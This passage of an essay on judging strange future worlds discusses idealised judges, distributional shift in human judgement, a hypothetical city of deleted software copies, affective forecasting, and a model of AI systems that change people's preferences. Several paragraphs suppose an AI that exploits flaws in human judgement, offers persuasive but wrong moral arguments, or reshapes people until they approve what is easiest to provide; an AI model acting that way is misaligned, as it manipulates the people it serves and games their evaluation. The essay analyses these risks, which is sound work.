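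Carlsmith still sees a use for idealised judges. His possible idealised selves may disagree about the mirrored machines, but hardly any would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. Suppose an AI could predict the views of 1,000 idealised versions of one person. If 990 of them rejected a future, that person would have a strong reason to reject it too, but if 520 preferred the machines and 480 the puppies, the person would have to choose. Carlsmith thinks some choices of this kind create a person's values instead of revealing them, so he would treat his idealised selves as advisers. He would trust them less as they became harder to understand.

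### Judgement outside its usual range

Dai compares human judgement to a machine-learning system. A program trained to recognise animals in daylight photographs may fail on photographs taken at night, a problem called distributional shift. It may also fail on an adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai suspects that people, too, judge sensibly only within a small range of situations, and that the limits of this range are hard to find.

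Even an AI sincerely trying to help could take people outside this range. It could give them power faster than their moral understanding develops, or offer them pleasures they can't resist. When they asked for advice, it could give them moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI searching for whatever people like most might in effect be searching for mistakes in their judgement, much as Armstrong's search through possible worlds finds flaws in the inspection.

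An AI safety researcher who discussed this with Dai thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. Image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to those they trained on, while explicit human reasoning has worked far outside the environments in which people evolved. People can also slow down when they notice that a situation is strange. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. He doubted this check would hold up against an AI searching hard for ways around it.

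Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection. If a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, they argued, a gut feeling that this is wrong should stop anyone from acting on the theory. Dai answered that instinct formed in a narrow range of situations and is no guide to the creatures in the computer game. These positions are compatible, because instinct may be a good reason to reject a familiar horror but no help in deciding whether saving the game makes it acceptable to switch it off.

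Dai suggested that an AI take its ultimate guidance from simulated people living together in a safe, familiar virtual environment, protected from sudden change and manipulation. Since simulating them might take too much computation at first, the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. The researcher objected that people in a situation may judge it better than people considering it from a distance. Someone else replied that the simulated people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. That works for tasting durian, but a judge who became a vampire to learn what that was like would no longer be the judge people had chosen.

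Dai's comparison gives a reason to distrust human judgement in very new situations, but it doesn't show how often that judgement would fail. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts on strange futures to check people's judgements against.

### Verdicts that may carry over

People can condemn some of what happens in a future without understanding everything about it. A visitor from 1925 who saw guards beating workers in a locked computer-chip factory could object without knowing what a chip was. If people today can likewise judge suffering, death and coercion in unfamiliar settings, they can rule out many terrible futures, however strange the technology.

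Some evidence suggests that agreement between judges depends heavily on the subject. *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), describes a 2022 system called jury learning. It predicts how individual raters would label an online comment, so that a user can choose a jury of particular kinds of people and see how it would vote. The juries that users chose reversed 14% of the decisions made by a standard program trained on everyone's combined labels. Decisions on comments about weddings, happiness and human trafficking were among the least likely to change, while those on comments about racism, mental illness and death or suicide were among the most likely.

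The raters judged whether comments were toxic, which is very different from judging whether a future is good, and they all lived at about the same time. Still, the results suggest checking each supposedly universal verdict separately, since people may agree that killing is wrong but disagree about many other questions about death.

In a hypothetical city in 2425, ten million people exist as software. Every morning, a resident called Ida divides into five copies. Four of them study, work or see friends, while the fifth does unpleasant work all day. In the evening, the software combines the four copies' memories into a single Ida and deletes the fifth copy along with its memories.

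| What the evaluator learns | A likely verdict today |
|---|---|
| The fifth copy is in agony all day | Very bad, if the copy can feel |
| Four copies become one person every evening | Unclear whether anyone dies |
| The fifth copy begs to continue, but the software deletes it | Killing by force, if the copy counts as a person |
| No copy ever objects, because a designer removed the wish to continue | Unclear whether this is consent or control |

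The verdict on agony carries over best to an unfamiliar future. Most people would object if a surgeon operated without an anaesthetic and then gave the patient a drug to forget it. An evaluator who isn't sure the copies can feel could still use this verdict, because with one such copy for each of ten million residents, even a 10% chance that they all feel pain means an expected million days of agony every day. The evening merger is harder to judge, because people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether Ida has lost anything.

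An evaluator could therefore reject versions of the city where people are in agony or pleading, but would have little basis for choosing between a city where people happily merge every night and one where nobody makes copies. Some judgments would also be too hasty, like the reader's reaction to the intensive care unit. And an AI searching for futures that pass a short list of tests may find that the easiest way to avoid coercion is to create people who never object.

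### What research on feelings and attitudes can show

Psychologists have studied a much smaller version of the problem, in which people predict how they will feel or change. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert are known for their work on the errors people make when predicting their own feelings. In 2013, they and Jordi Quoidbach argued that people tend to underestimate how much they will change.

An error in predicting feelings matters for a decision only if it changes which option looks best. Suppose someone expects to rate life in one city at +8 and in another at +4, but would actually rate them at +4 and +2. The forecasts are twice as high as they should be, yet the person still chooses the better city. If the true ratings were +4 and +5, the forecasts would be more accurate on average, but the person would choose the worse city. Evidence that people exaggerate their future feelings therefore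 doesn't by itself show that they choose badly.

Researchers also have to ask the same question before and after the event. A voter may correctly predict that she will feel miserable whenever she thinks about a lost election, yet report a good mood a month later because she is thinking about something else. If researchers then ask about her general mood, her forecast will look less accurate than it was.

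Underestimating how much one will change matters more directly for the delegation chain. People who think their present values are nearly final will see little reason to leave decisions to later judges, and may approve something irreversible that they would later regret. This supports keeping options open. However, studies of individuals can track change only within a lifetime, among people who keep the same kind of body and much of the same culture.

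Extending such results over centuries is uncertain. Suppose people expect to replace 10% of their values every decade but actually replace 15%. After ten years, they are wrong by only five percentage points. If the same rates continued across generations for two centuries, they would predict that about 12% of the original values survive, when only about 4% would. Even the mistaken forecast has most values disappearing. But values probably don't all change at the same rate. A dislike of severe pain may last as long as people can feel it, while a taste in music may last ten years.

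Many people objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, before the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. It is now a routine treatment in many countries. Attitudes can change once a technology becomes familiar, but that alone does not show that people's first reactions to a strange technology are unreliable.

That conclusion depends on why they changed their minds. Some had feared that the children would be unhealthy, and could learn from the children's health whether they were right. Others believed it was wrong to create embryos outside the body. No medical result could refute that belief, but people may have dropped it because they met families who had used IVF or got used to the idea. People can also get used to bad practices. Several governments once routinely sterilised people without their consent, which officials considered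 normal and later generations condemned.

Someone judging a predicted technology could separate forecasts from moral claims in the same way, before it is built. "This implant will make people lonely" is a forecast that a small, reversible trial could test. The objection that nobody should be able to read another person's thoughts is a moral claim, and it may still hold even if the trial goes well. If people later drop that claim, this is only weak evidence that it was mistaken, especially if the implant itself influenced them.

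### Whose preferences count when an AI changes them

Shen and colleagues describe this last problem with a model from a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and others. An ordinary model of decision-making gives a fixed value to taking action *a* in situation *s*. Carroll's version adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value becomes *R*(*s*, *a*, θ), and the AI's actions can change θ as well as *s*. Developers must then decide which θ the AI should use when it compares plans.

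Suppose a city can keep its street markets or replace them with home deliveries. Residents today would rate the city 8 out of 10 with markets and 3 with deliveries. Their preferences will stay the same if the city keeps the markets, but if it switches to deliveries, after ten years they will prefer the quiet and rate their city 9. The table compares several possible rules for choosing between the two.

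| How the AI scores each plan | Keep the markets | Replace them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's preferences | 8 | 3 | Keep |
| By the preferences each plan eventually produces | 8 | 9 | Replace |
| By whichever of those two scores is lower | 8 | 3 | Keep |
| By preferences at the time, averaged over 50 years | 8 | 7.8 | Keep |
| By preferences at the time, averaged over 100 years | 8 | 8.4 | Replace |

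Judging a plan by the preferences it produces gives the AI a reason to change people until they like whatever is easiest to provide. Averaging people's preferences over time weakens this incentive, but the choice of plan then depends on how far ahead the AI looks. Today's preferences seem to be the safest standard for the markets.

Now suppose the city bans women from owning property and must decide whether to keep the ban. Most residents support it, so the average rating today is 8 for keeping it and 3 for lifting it. Ten years after the city lifts the ban, residents rate life without it at 9. Every number is the same as before, and so is every choice in the table, but following today's preferences would now preserve an injustice. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to consider not only the ratings but also what the preferences are about and how they changed.

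Shen and colleagues argue that alignment should work in both directions, with AI systems adapting to people and people learning to understand, criticise and adapt to AI systems. Whether this would be good for the residents depends largely on whether they can still criticise. If they say they prefer the quiet after trying deliveries, and they can still bring back the markets, their preference is useful evidence. It is much weaker evidence if the AI has spent ten years discouraging them from remembering what the markets were like.

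Developers could try to remove the incentive by giving the AI no credit for approval that its own actions caused. They would then have to estimate what people would have wanted without the AI, which would be difficult because advertisers, politicians and other AI systems would also have influenced them. The rule would also give the AI no credit for changes of mind that people welcome. For example, an AI might change what residents want by truthfully telling them how the property ban affects women.
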